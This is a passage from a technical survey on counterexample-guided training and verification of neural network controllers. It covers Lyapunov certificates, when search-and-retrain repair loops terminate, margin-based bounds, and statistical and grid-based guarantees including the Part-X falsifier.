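The results were the same for the planar quadrotor, except that no proof was attempted for the full method. Retraining on counterexamples alone failed completely, even with the growing box. Li and colleagues explain that without a good start, training cannot easily remove counterexamples, so they accumulate.

The fall condition suggests one reason. If a trajectory leaves a level set of V, V must rise somewhere along it. An untrained controller produces many such trajectories, and each contains at least one counterexample. Changing V can move these counterexamples to other states but cannot remove them. The search then finds the new ones and adds them to the store, and the stored states may require conflicting changes.

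Only a better controller would help, but training pushes the controller to steer downhill on V, even if V slopes the wrong way. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), which has a false minimum at about x = 0.9. A controller that steers downhill takes a state from 1 to 0.9 and leaves it there. V neither falls nor rises at that point, so the loss max(0, ∇V(x)·v(x)) is zero and training stalls. Requiring V to fall by a positive margin helps but does not always prevent this. PolarNet instead uses a network for V that cannot have a second minimum.

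After a good first stage, by contrast, most trajectories already converge and V has roughly the right shape. The remaining violations are small, and correcting one is less likely to create others. Some disruption is still normal. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), the training loss rises whenever new counterexamples are added to the data. The loop makes progress only if the loss falls again before the next counterexamples are added.

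Random sampling failed because the region is a very small part of the box. For the cart and pole, it fills about 0.6 per cent of the final box, so only about six of a thousand random states would fall inside the region.

The controllers trained only in the first stage brought every sampled trajectory to the target, yet gradient search found violations in every run. The experiment does not show whether each violation was a harmless bump in V or led to a rare failure that the sample missed.

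The ablation did not include the usual alternative, a simple linear controller, so it does not show that this particular first stage is necessary. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also report that joint training from random weights often fails. They first train the network to imitate a linear controller designed for states near the target, then fit V to that controller, and then train both on counterexamples. With this start, 59 of their 60 runs on two systems with two state variables ended in a proof. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) run the counterexample stage before enlarging the region, but they too begin by imitating linear controllers. The counterexample loop seems to need a roughly working controller to start from, whichever method provides it. According to Li and colleagues, linear starts need careful tuning and tend to lead to small regions.

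### Disturbances and a reward for growth

The fall condition assumes an exact model and no outside forces. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, replace it with two conditions that must hold for every allowed disturbance d and every allowed error in the model:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ ρ

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ γ²|d(t)|² − |e(t)|²

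The first condition keeps the state inside the level set V ≤ ρ. The second now lets V rise, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance d. In this condition, e is the deviation that the controller should keep small, here the pendulum's angle and speed. Summing the second condition over all time steps shows that the total of |e|² is at most V(x(0)) plus γ² times the total of |d|².

A counterexample now combines a state, a disturbance and a model error. The program uses gradients to search for the worst combinations and stores what it finds in a ranked buffer. Training uses random samples and points from the buffer.

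A third term in the loss rewards a larger region. Before training, the program picks 1,024 anchor states around the edge of the region it can already guarantee. Each anchor state x adds max(0, V(x)/ρ − 1) to the average. An anchor inside the current region adds zero. If ρ = 2, an anchor with V(x) = 2.6 adds 0.3. Training can reduce this penalty by reshaping V until the region includes the anchor.

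The test system was a pendulum. In one experiment a disturbance acted on the motor torque, and in the other the torque could differ from the command by up to 25 per cent. The proved areas, in terms of angle and speed, were:

| Method | Disturbance | Uncertain torque |
|---|---|---|
| Older matrix method, original controller | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, original controller and V | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| V retrained, original controller | 10.8 | 7.1 |
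| Both retrained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final area in the first experiment is 78 times that of the matrix method. Most of the improvement came from the verifier, α,β-CROWN, which proved an area 51 times as large for the same controller and V. Training then enlarged that area by about half. Training both networks took 6 minutes in the first experiment and 19 in the second, while verification took 26 and 96 minutes, respectively.

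This controller has internal memory, and the areas include every combination of angle and speed that is in the guaranteed region for at least one memory setting. An engineer therefore has to choose a suitable setting at the start of a run.

### Searching when the model comes from data

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies the same loop to systems whose equations are partly unknown. The engineer supplies a list of terms that may appear in the equations, and the program estimates their coefficients from measurements. It then trains the controller and V on the estimated model.

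The paper proposes generating counterexamples with gradient search, particle swarm optimisation or a generative network that learns to turn random numbers into states with a high training loss. It does not compare the three. Gradient search alone was enough for a chaotic three-variable system and a pendulum, while the third example, a magnetically levitated ball, combined it with particle swarm optimisation. None of the examples used the generative network, so its value for this task is unknown.

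In all three examples, dReal proved the conditions everywhere except in a small ball around the target. Inside that region, the paper approximates the closed loop as linear and bounds the error. This would establish convergence to the exact target, which the two-stage method does not. However, the program estimates the error bound from the largest curvature at sampled states, so this part is not a strict proof. For the levitated ball, the argument would fail if the true bound were about 55 per cent larger than the estimate.

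With noisy measurements, the conditions must hold for every model consistent with the data. The bound on the total noise grows with the number of samples, so more data can make the proof harder. For the pendulum, the method still worked with 1,000 samples.

### The guaranteed starts as a result of training

Because training and verification determine which initial states have a guarantee, bad training may shrink the guaranteed region instead of producing a failure message. A single violation can remove a large part of the region. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) lowers the level of V that bounds the region to the smallest value of V at any counterexample found. If violations occur at V = 0.7, 0.85 and 0.93, only states with V below 0.7 remain, even in directions with no violation. For a quadratic V with six state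 variables, lowering the level from 0.9 to 0.7 removes more than half of the region's volume.

Training can also shrink the region almost to the target, since this may be the easiest way to lower a loss that penalises only violations inside the region. Junnarkar and colleagues counteract this with their anchor states, and Niloy and colleagues use a similar term that lowers V at random states so that more of them fall inside the level set.

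The form of V also matters. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms with controllers of the same size. After they extended the proofs beyond the training box, a network that keeps V between two quadratic functions gave the largest average region for a pendulum, 821 compared with 324 for a plain quadratic V. For a path-following vehicle, the quadratic V gave a larger average region than the network, 56 compared with 24.

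An engineer who needs a guarantee for a particular X0 still has to check that the region contains all of X0. A region with a large volume can extend far in one direction and still miss part of X0 in another.

### What a failed certificate leaves open

A Lyapunov function with a completed proof is called a certificate. A controller may be stable even if the attempt to find a certificate fails. Under mild conditions, every stable target has a Lyapunov function that covers its whole region of attraction. Zhong and colleagues use this classical theorem in their analysis, but it doesn't provide the function, and training may settle on the wrong one. In the example with states (a, b), a² + b² fails but a² + 4b² works for the same system.

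In the pendulum experiments of Junnarkar and colleagues, retraining V alone enlarged the proved area from 8.2 to 10.8, so the controller already worked from initial conditions that the first V could not certify. Initial conditions outside the proved region are not known failures, because the matrix method left out nearly all of the area that α,β-CROWN later proved with the same V.

An attempt at a proof can also fail because it runs out of time. dReal gave no answer for the cart and pole, and α,β-CROWN took 21 hours to verify the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli count a run as unsuccessful if it has no proof after 15 minutes.

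When the verifier returns a state that violates the stability conditions, an engineer can simulate the closed loop from that state. If the trajectory converges to the equilibrium, the controller does not fail from there, and the Lyapunov function V is the first thing to change. If the trajectory settles somewhere else or keeps moving away, the controller needs correcting.

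## Whether the loop of search and retraining must end

A limit on the number of rounds, such as the 25 that Clavière and colleagues allow, stops any loop. Without a limit, the loop could continue forever, with every retraining succeeding and every search still finding a new counterexample. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines when this can happen. It covers networks, such as image classifiers, that are checked on single inputs. For these networks, a counterexample is an input with an unacceptable output, and there is no trajectory to simulate.

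### Infinitely many constraints and a finite list

Boetius and colleagues treat the loop as a method for robust optimisation, which means optimising under a constraint that must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity:

minimise J(W) subject to s(x, W) ≥ 0 for every x ∈ X

Here J measures what the engineer wants to keep small, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. The score s(x, W) is non-negative if the network's output for the input x is acceptable. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so there are infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces them with a finite list that grows:

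1. Find weights that minimise J while satisfying the constraint for every stored input.
2. Search X for the input with the lowest score under these weights.
3. If that score is non-negative, stop. Otherwise store the input and go back to step 1.

For a controller, x is a starting state, X is the initial set X0, and s is the robustness of the trajectory. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, set up the loop this way, with average reward as the quantity to maximise. They state that the controller is safe if a verifier does the search and the loop ends, but that the loop is not guaranteed to end.

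If the loop ends, the final weights are optimal, because they minimise J under a subset of the constraints and satisfy all of them. Any better weights that satisfied every constraint would also have satisfied that subset, so step 1 would not have returned the final weights. The same reasoning works for local minima. It uses no property of the network, so it also holds for closed loops, provided that retraining finds a minimum and the search is exact.

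Boetius and Leue point out that step 1 is harder for a controller, because each check of a constraint takes a simulation and the gradients can explode over a long trajectory. They propose training a second network, a safety critic, to predict the lowest safety score along the trajectory from a given start. With a critic, the procedure can run forever for a new reason. After the controller changes, the critic may no longer predict the original failures, and the controller can then return to its original weights. Keeping the old unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data prevents this cycle. Boetius and Leue do not test the method experimentally.

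### Models for which the loop always ends

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends if the score is linear in x and X is a closed, bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. A linear function on such a region takes its lowest value at a corner, so every worst counterexample is a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the search must eventually return one that is already stored. Retraining has made the score non-negative at every stored corner, and the returned corner has the lowest score in X, so no counterexamples remain.

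The proof extends to single neurons, including linear classifiers, when X is a box. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, a neuron's output either never falls or never rises. From any worst input, one can therefore move along each axis in turn to a side of the box without raising the score, and end at a corner.

If the worst input is always a corner, an engineer can store all the corners at the start and skip the loop. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear models that predict where a key sits in a sorted database. With a permitted error of 100 positions, solving the problem at once produced a correct model in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for the two methods that used a loop.

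The corner argument also applies to closed loops in which the physics and the controller are both linear and the specification combines linear predicates using only "and" and "always". For fixed weights, each later state is then a linear function of the starting state. Robustness is therefore the minimum of several linear functions, and its lowest value over a box occurs at a corner. A box with six variables has 64 corners, so the loop would need at most 64 counterexamples. The argument fails if the specification contains "eventually" or "or", which introduce a maximum, or if the controller is a neural network. Yaghoubi and Fainekos included the corners in the quadrotor's first set of training samples, but the falsifier still found three counterexamples.

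### When the loop can run for ever

The loop can fail to end if X is unbounded. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a small network whose repair problem, in its simplest form, has one weight θ:

minimise max(0, −θ) subject to max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

If the loop starts at θ = 0, every x ≥ 0 is a worst counterexample, and the search may return x = 0. The constraint for x = 0 allows θ ≥ 1 or θ ≤ −1, and the objective favours θ ≥ 1. If retraining sets θ = 1, the search can return x = 1, retraining then sets θ = 2, and so on. No positive θ works, because x can always be larger. Each round moves the loop further from the correct answer, θ = −1.

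This example is of little relevance to most controllers, because their initial sets are bounded. If x could not exceed 10, the loop would end by the time θ reached 11. Gradient training would also get stuck instead of continuing forever, because the score is flat around the counterexamples.

For neural networks with a bounded X, Boetius and colleagues could prove neither that the loop always ends nor that it can run forever. The corner argument does not apply because the worst input may lie anywhere inside X and can move whenever the weights change. A proof that the loop can run forever cannot rely on counterexamples diverging to infinity, because X is bounded.

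A simple problem shows that a bounded X and an exact search for the worst counterexample are not enough in general. Keep θ as close as possible to 2, subject to 1 + x² − 2xθ ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 2. For θ in this range, the worst x equals θ and has a score of 1 − θ², so only values of θ up to 1 are acceptable. The loop runs as follows:

| Round | θ | Worst x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
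| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 1.025 | −0.051 |
| 4 | 1.0003 | 1.0003 | −0.0006 |

The weight approaches 1 very quickly but never reaches it. The score here is quadratic in x, whereas the networks that Boetius and colleagues mainly consider are piecewise linear, so this example does not settle whether the loop must end for those networks. It does suggest that if the loop never ends, that may be only because it keeps correcting violations too small to matter.

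Their question still appears to be open. Boetius and Leue repeated in 2024 that the loop has no general guarantee of ending. More recently, Kresse and colleagues, citing the 2023 analysis, wrote that repair by fine-tuning loses any such guarantee. Their own procedure, ReachECO, provably ends because it chooses among finitely many controllers.

Whether suitable weights exist at all is a separate question. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places it in a complexity class for statements about real numbers of the form "some weights exist such that every input passes". The class indicates how hard the question is to decide in the worst case, not how many rounds a particular loop will take.

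### Why the choice of counterexample matters

A verifier needs only one counterexample to show that a network fails, so most verifiers stop at the first one they find. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop may then run for ever even if the model is linear and X is bounded. Their example is

minimise |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1

The answer is θ = 1. Training without constraints gives θ = 0, and any x above θ is a counterexample. Each time the program stores one, retraining raises θ just far enough to equal it. Suppose the search returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with 1/2 − 1/(N+2) in round N:

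| Round | θ before the search | Counterexample found | Its violation | Violation at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 0.700 |

After 1,000 rounds θ is about 0.499, and it never passes 1/2. Every counterexample is genuine and every repair succeeds, but half of X still fails. If the search instead looks for the worst counterexample, it returns x = 1 in the first round, retraining sets θ to 1, and the loop ends.

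This problem was already known in semi-infinite programming, which deals with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, used a similar example to refute a published claim that any violated constraint is good enough. They also proved that each counterexample need only be at least a fixed fraction as bad as the worst one, as long as both sets are closed and bounded, the functions are continuous, and each finite problem is solved to its global optimum. In the table, this fraction falls from 17 per cent in round 1 to 5 per cent in round 4, and then towards zero.

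Their theorem guarantees that the loop converges to the right answer, but not that it ends. If every counterexample in the example is half as bad as the worst, θ goes through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1 without ever reaching it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the loop would end after seven counterexamples.

Choosing the worst counterexample each time doesn't always make the loop short, either. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) describes a small problem in which the standard method, which always adds the most violated constraint, needs 27 points to converge.

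Choosing counterexamples carefully seems to matter less in program synthesis, where a similar loop searches for a correct program. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) shows that using the smallest counterexamples under a chosen ordering lets the loop solve no more problems than using arbitrary counterexamples. The difference probably arises because programs are discrete, while a network's weights can improve by ever smaller amounts.

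### A margin that limits the number of counterexamples

In both endless examples with a bounded X, retraining corrects each counterexample only just enough. Requiring a positive margin changes this. The following condition for controllers is an informal derivation, not a theorem from Boetius and colleagues. It makes three assumptions:

- After each retraining, every stored starting state xᵢ has a robustness of at least ε, where ε > 0.
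- Under all the weights that the loop uses, robustness changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states.
- The initial set X0 is bounded.

Let x be a new counterexample, so that ρ(x, W) < 0. For any stored xᵢ,

ε < ρ(xᵢ, W) − ρ(x, W) ≤ L |x − xᵢ|

and therefore |x − xᵢ| > ε/L. Each new counterexample lies more than ε/L from all the earlier ones. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points spaced this far apart, so the search must eventually come back empty. This holds for any genuine counterexamples, not only the worst ones.

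In the example with θ − x, L is 1. With a margin of 0.1, retraining sets θ to the largest stored x plus 0.1, so the next counterexample must be more than 0.1 higher than that x. At most ten such points fit between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the search could return all ten, for example 0.01, 0.12, 0.23 and so on up to 1.00. The loop then ends with θ = 1.1, slightly more than necessary. In the quadratic example, a margin of 0.01 ends the loop after three counterexamples.

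*Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023) uses a related argument for linear systems whose equations are uncertain. Its counterexamples are possible versions of the equations. The proof shows that each new one lies at least a fixed distance outside the region spanned by the earlier ones, so the loop ends after finitely many rounds.

The starting rectangle for the quadrotor of Yaghoubi and Fainekos measures 0.03 by 0.05. If ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the spacing is 0.005. Covering the rectangle with squares whose diagonal is at most 0.005 takes 9 × 15 = 135 squares, and each can contain at most one counterexample. The actual loop found three, so the bound is a poor estimate of the number found in practice. The bound also grows quickly with the number of variables. For a six-dimensional box with sides ten times the spacing, the same calculation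 gives 25⁶, or about 244 million.

### Where the assumptions fail

Retraining may leave some stored starts below the margin ε because gradient ascent gets stuck, the network is too small, or the specification leaves no room for the margin. The program could then keep training forever. If it limits the time for each retraining and stops when any stored start is still below ε at the end of that time, the other two assumptions guarantee that the procedure ends, either because the search finds no failures or because retraining fails.

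Most of the loops described so far do not enforce this condition, because they do not recheck every stored start after retraining. Müller and colleagues discard old scenarios, so a new counterexample can lie right next to an old one. Yaghoubi's loop would need to recheck every stored start after each retraining, with a threshold of ε instead of zero, to enforce the condition.

L is harder to control because it depends on the weights. A network can correct a failure by changing its behaviour only in a very narrow region around the stored start. Robustness is then ε at that start and negative a short distance away. If each repair is narrower than the last, L grows without limit, the required spacing shrinks towards zero, and infinitely many counterexamples can fit into X0.

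A closed loop makes this worse because differences between trajectories can grow at every step. If one step can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.1, 35 steps can enlarge it about 28 times. If retraining raises the factor to 1.2, 35 steps can enlarge it about 590 times. The spacing then shrinks 21-fold, and the limit on counterexamples for the quadrotor rises from 135 to more than 50,000.

Keeping every weight within fixed limits prevents L from growing indefinitely, provided the physics has no sudden jumps, such as collisions. Alsmeier and colleagues' limit on how quickly the network's output can change would do this more directly. Tighter limits also restrict what the controller can do, so retraining may fail where an unrestricted network would have succeeded.

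### Counting controllers instead of starting states

The same spacing argument works for the weights. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, use it to prove that a loop of optimisation and worst-case search ends when it ignores violations below a tolerance. In terms of controllers, a counterexample has negative robustness under the current weights and a robustness of at least ε under all later ones. If robustness changes by at most G per unit change in the weights, every later set of weights lies more than ε/G from the current one. When all the weights stay within a ball of radius R, the number of rounds is at most

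(2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ

where n is the number of weights and biases. Mutapcic and Boyd print the bound without the 2, apparently because they use the diameter of a ball where its volume formula needs the radius.

This proof does not require convexity, so it covers neural networks, but the exponent makes the bound too large to be useful as a forecast. With 2RG/ε = 10 and the quadrotor network's 199 weights and biases, the bound exceeds 10²⁰⁷. Counting starting states instead gives a much smaller number because the initial set has only two dimensions.

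*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) uses a margin in the same way for functions that determine when a controller should switch between modes. Each counterexample eliminates the current candidate and a small ball of candidates around it, so if the set of candidates is bounded, they run out after finitely many rounds. When none remain, a suitable candidate may still exist with too small a margin, so the paper suggests halving the margin and restarting the search.

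Convexity makes the search for some Lyapunov functions more efficient. Suppose the candidates for the earlier system, which moves from (a, b) to (0.5a + b, 0.5b), have the form V = pa² + qb² with unknown p and q. At the counterexample (0, 1), V falls only if p + 0.25q < q, or p < 0.75q. This rules out every candidate on one side of a straight line in the (p, q) plane, including a² + b². If the program always proposes a candidate near the centre of the remaining region, each counterexample removes a substantial part of that region. The loop therefore ends with either a valid function or proof that the region of valid candidates is smaller than a chosen size.

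In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) extend this approach to systems that the program can only sample. They report that existing termination proofs for such loops also work by turning the search into a convex problem. This is not possible for neural network weights, because the acceptable weights do not generally form a convex region. Two hidden neurons can exchange all their weights without changing the controller, but averaging the two sets of weights usually gives a different controller, which may fail.

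### How many rounds the loop takes in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested whether arbitrary counterexamples cause endless loops in real repairs. They compared a verifier that stops at the first counterexample with a version of the same verifier that continues until it has found the worst. The networks included 34 from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, which sometimes rated "clear of conflict" as the least advisable option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The other tasks were to make classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and particle collisions resistant to small input changes, and to limit the errors of networks that look up database positions. The success rates were:

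| Networks | Repairs attempted | Worst counterexample | First counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Digit classifier | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database lookup | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% |

Repair more often took fewer rounds with the worst counterexample, except on the database networks, where the number of rounds was the same. But for the two larger kinds of network, ACAS Xu and the digit classifier, finding the worst counterexample usually took so long that the whole repair was slower. All the additional failures with this method were due to the three-hour time limit. For the small networks, the two methods usually finished within 30 seconds of each other. Accuracy after repair was almost the same.

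None of the failed repairs took an unusually large number of rounds. They failed because time ran out or because retraining could not remove the counterexamples. The repair program aimed for a small positive margin of 0.0001 at each stored counterexample, so the spacing argument applies in principle. But with such a small margin, the argument allows an enormous number of rounds, so it cannot explain why the loops were short.

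Running a fast falsifier before the verifier made repair faster still in many cases. For the digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues used a gradient search with ten random starts and called the verifier only when that search found nothing. This method was fastest in 70 per cent of the repairs, and using only the verifier that stops at the first counterexample was fastest in 26 per cent. The gradient search took about a tenth of the verifier's time and sometimes found more severe violations. On ACAS Xu, however, it generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier found them about ten times as fast as the verifier, but total repair time fell by a smaller factor because some repairs then needed more rounds or a longer final proof.

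These results favour a falsifier even more strongly for controllers, because verifying a closed loop can take hours while one simulation is usually quick. After finding a failure, a falsifier can also run a few more simulations to search for a worse one nearby. This does not guarantee the fixed fraction that Harwood and colleagues require, but it makes a long series of tiny corrections less likely.

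Mutapcic and Boyd also found that loops end far sooner than their bound suggests, typically after about ten rounds. In one test, they designed an array of 40 antennas whose positions were slightly uncertain. The loop met a tolerance of 0.0001 after 20 rounds, and the design was already very good after ten. In another test, they limited the number of stored constraints by keeping only the most violated ones. Progress became slower and more erratic, but the loop still converged. Their basic proof does not cover this variation, which resembles the fixed-size counterexample store in Li and colleagues' two-stage method. Both tests were convex problems, in which each optimisation step reliably finds the best solution, whereas retraining a neural network is not guaranteed to find it.

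## What it shows when the search finds no more failures

When a loop of search and retraining ends successfully, it returns a controller with no known failures. How much an engineer can conclude from this depends on the check that the controller passed last:

| Reason for stopping | What it establishes about the final controller |
|---|---|
| Every start in the training sample set passes | The specification holds from those starts |
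| The falsifier has used up its budget | The specification holds from the starts simulated in the last search |
| A test on fresh random starts finds no failure | At a stated confidence level, the failing share of the initial set is below a known limit |
| Every point of a fine enough grid passes with a margin | The specification holds from the whole initial set, if robustness changes no faster than assumed |
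| A verifier completes its proof | The specification holds from the whole initial set, under the verifier's assumptions |

FlexiFal, a tool described in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025), stops when it confirms a counterexample or runs out of time, and it reports running out of time as a failure. In a retraining loop, however, a search that finds no counterexample counts as a success and ends the loop.

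### A test on fresh random starts

Suppose the controller fails from a share p of the initial set, measured by volume. One uniform random start passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent starts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives the limit

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n, with confidence 1 − δ

For 250 starts and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. If the true share were larger, at least 95 per cent of such tests would find at least one failure. The probability that a particular controller is below the limit also depends on how common good controllers are, so it need not be 95 per cent.

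A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many starts, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million starts. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes only 2.3 times as many. The number of starts needed does not depend on the number of state variables.

A test can also tolerate some failures. Hashemi and colleagues allow nine in 100,000 random starts, which means, at 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 0.016 per cent of starts fail. With no failures, the limit would be 0.003 per cent.

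The formula does not apply to a directed falsifier, even after thousands of simulations, because the initial conditions it tries are not independent and may all lie in one part of the initial set.

### Why each retrained controller needs a new test

The training sample set cannot serve as the random test. Retraining changed the weights until those starts passed, so their success is weak evidence about other starts. A random test also stops being independent of the controller once its result affects the weights. If the 180th start fails and the program retrains on it, the 179 earlier passes came from the controller as it was before retraining.

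Fresh starts are not enough if the loop keeps testing until some controller passes. Suppose retraining produces 20 controllers, each of which fails from 1.2 per cent of the initial set. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 250 starts, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing δ by the number of tests m corrects for this:

p ≤ ln(m/δ) / n

For 20 tests of 250 starts each, the limit rises to 2.4 per cent. Using 500 starts per test brings it back to 1.2 per cent. If the number of tests is not known in advance, test number k can use δ/(k(k+1)) in place of δ, because these values never add up to more than δ. With 250 starts, the twentieth test then gives a limit of 3.6 per cent.

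Using only the falsifier during the loop and running the random test at the end takes less computation. Controllers that the falsifier rejects never reach the random test, so they do not count towards m.

### When a small failing share still matters

The limit applies to the fraction of the initial set, by volume, from which the controller fails, and the failure rate in use can be different. Suppose a delivery drone may take off from anywhere in a field and fails only from a patch that covers 0.5 per cent of it. If the charging station stands on that patch and 40 per cent of flights begin there, 40 per cent of flights fail. Sampling the test's initial conditions from records of real use would give a limit on the failure rate in use.

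Rare failures also become likely over many runs. If one start in 10,000 fails and all starts are equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is 63 per cent.

A controller that fails from only a small share of starting states is still vulnerable if an opponent can choose the starting state. For instance, a pursuit drone's opponent can run a falsifier on a copy of the controller and then approach from the one direction that defeats it.

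The share of initial states from which the controller fails also depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the initial set. Doubling the set's volume by adding only states from which the controller succeeds halves this share, even though the controller still fails from the same states as before.

### Covering the whole initial set

A grid of simulations can prove the specification for every start if robustness cannot change too quickly between grid points. Suppose that robustness is at least ε at every grid point g and changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every start x lies within ε/L of some grid point, then

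ρ(x) ≥ ρ(g) − L|x − g| ≥ ε − L(ε/L) = 0

The grid's covering radius is the largest distance from any start to its nearest grid point. If this radius is slightly below ε/L, the robustness is strictly positive everywhere.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 2 as before, 40 grid points are enough for a proof over the starting rectangle of Yaghoubi and Fainekos's quadrotor, but if L = 40, the proof needs about 12,000. Without a value for L, Yaghoubi's own fine grid would not have been a proof even if every point had passed.

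The table shows the cost for different numbers of state variables, each with a range of length 1:

| State variables | Grid points, ten per axis | Covering radius | Random starts for a 1.2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 250 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.12 | 250 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 0.17 | 250 |

At 1,000 simulations per second, the 12-variable grid would take about 32 years. It would also leave larger gaps than the two-variable grid, because the centre of a cell is further from the corners in higher dimensions. Keeping the radius at 0.07 would require 25 points per axis, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ points in all.

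An adaptive grid needs fewer points than a uniform one. An initial condition with ten times the robustness covers ten times the distance, so a program can use large cells where robustness is high and small ones where it is close to zero.

Finding a reliable L is often harder than running the simulations, though a reachability verifier doesn't need one. The steepest change between sampled starts is only an estimate of L, and both the estimate and the grid can miss a narrow fault between two points. In a system with collisions or sudden switching, robustness may jump, in which case no finite L exists.

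### What "almost surely" means for a limited search

Yaghoubi writes that if the falsifier has coverage guarantees and finds no more counterexamples, the specification holds on the initial set "almost surely", which in probability theory means with probability 1. Such guarantees usually hold only as the number of simulations approaches infinity.

Uniform random sampling is the simplest example. If the share p of initial conditions that fail is positive, an endless search finds a failure with probability 1, but every real search stops. If p is one in a million, a search of 1,500 simulations will find no failures 99.85 per cent of the time. Even an endless random search can miss failures that fill no volume, such as those at a single initial condition or along a line of them.

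Some falsifiers also measure how thoroughly their tests cover the search space. Dang (2018), in *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes using this coverage to quantify how correct a system is when testing finds no bug. However, coverage describes only where the tests are, so deriving a limit on failures from it requires another assumption, such as a value for L or a statistical model of robustness.

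### Part-X: an estimate from a limited number of simulations

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, address the case in which a search has used up its budget and found nothing. Their falsifier divides the search space into regions and estimates how much of it fails. In each region it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness at untested starts and gives a standard error for each prediction. It works as follows:

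1. Simulate some spread-out starts in the region and fit the model.
2. Add starts where the model expects to find lower robustness than any seen so far.
3. Compute a plausible range for each prediction, about two standard errors either way.
4. If even the lowest plausible value in the region is positive, classify the region as satisfying. If even the highest is negative, classify it as violating. Otherwise cut the region in two and repeat.
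5. Keep testing the classified regions, mainly those where the model still expects failures, and reopen any whose classification no longer holds.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or every region is either classified or too small to cut.

Suppose the lowest prediction in a region is 0.8. With a standard error of 0.3 at that point, the lowest plausible value there is 0.8 − 1.96 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is positive. With a standard error of 0.5, the lowest plausible value is −0.18, so Part-X splits the region.

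Pedrielli and colleagues tested the method on the F-16 recovery system, with slightly different ranges for the starting angles from the competition's. They varied the starting altitude and ran Part-X 50 times at each, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. These are five of the eight altitudes:

| Starting altitude | Runs that found a crash | Lowest robustness found | Estimated failing share, per million | 95% interval |
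|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | −38.5 ft | 687 | 671 to 702 |
| 2,338 ft | 35 | −0.45 ft | 4.9 | 0 to 12 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | −0.04 ft | 3.3 | 0 to 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0.06 ft | 3.1 | 0 to 8.8 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 11.6 ft | 0.004 | 0 to 0.048 |

At 2,300 feet, the estimate agrees well with random sampling, which gave 679 per million. At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 uniform random starts produced no crash, so the failing share is at most 12 per million at 95 per cent confidence, but Part-X found crashes in four runs. The two results are compatible because, if the true share is 3.3 per million, 250,000 random starts have a 43 per cent chance of missing every failure.

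The estimate barely differs between 2,338.4 feet, where failures exist, and 2,338.5 feet, where no run found any. Both intervals include zero. Pedrielli and colleagues let the engineer decide whether to accept a possible failing share this small or continue sampling.

They also prove a guarantee that holds for a finite number of simulations. It limits the volume that Part-X classifies wrongly. In the proof, the chance that a region exceeds its permitted error is at most

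( ln(1/q) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1 ) / n

where n is the number of samples in the region, α is the chosen significance level and q is a probability taken from the statistical model. With 40 samples, α = 0.05 and q = 0.5, this is 0.30. The guarantee for several regions multiplies their chances of staying within the limit, so for ten such regions it holds with a probability of at least 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent. It therefore says very little unless each region has many samples. The proof also assumes that the settings of the statistical model are known, whereas in practice the program has to estimate them from the same simulations.

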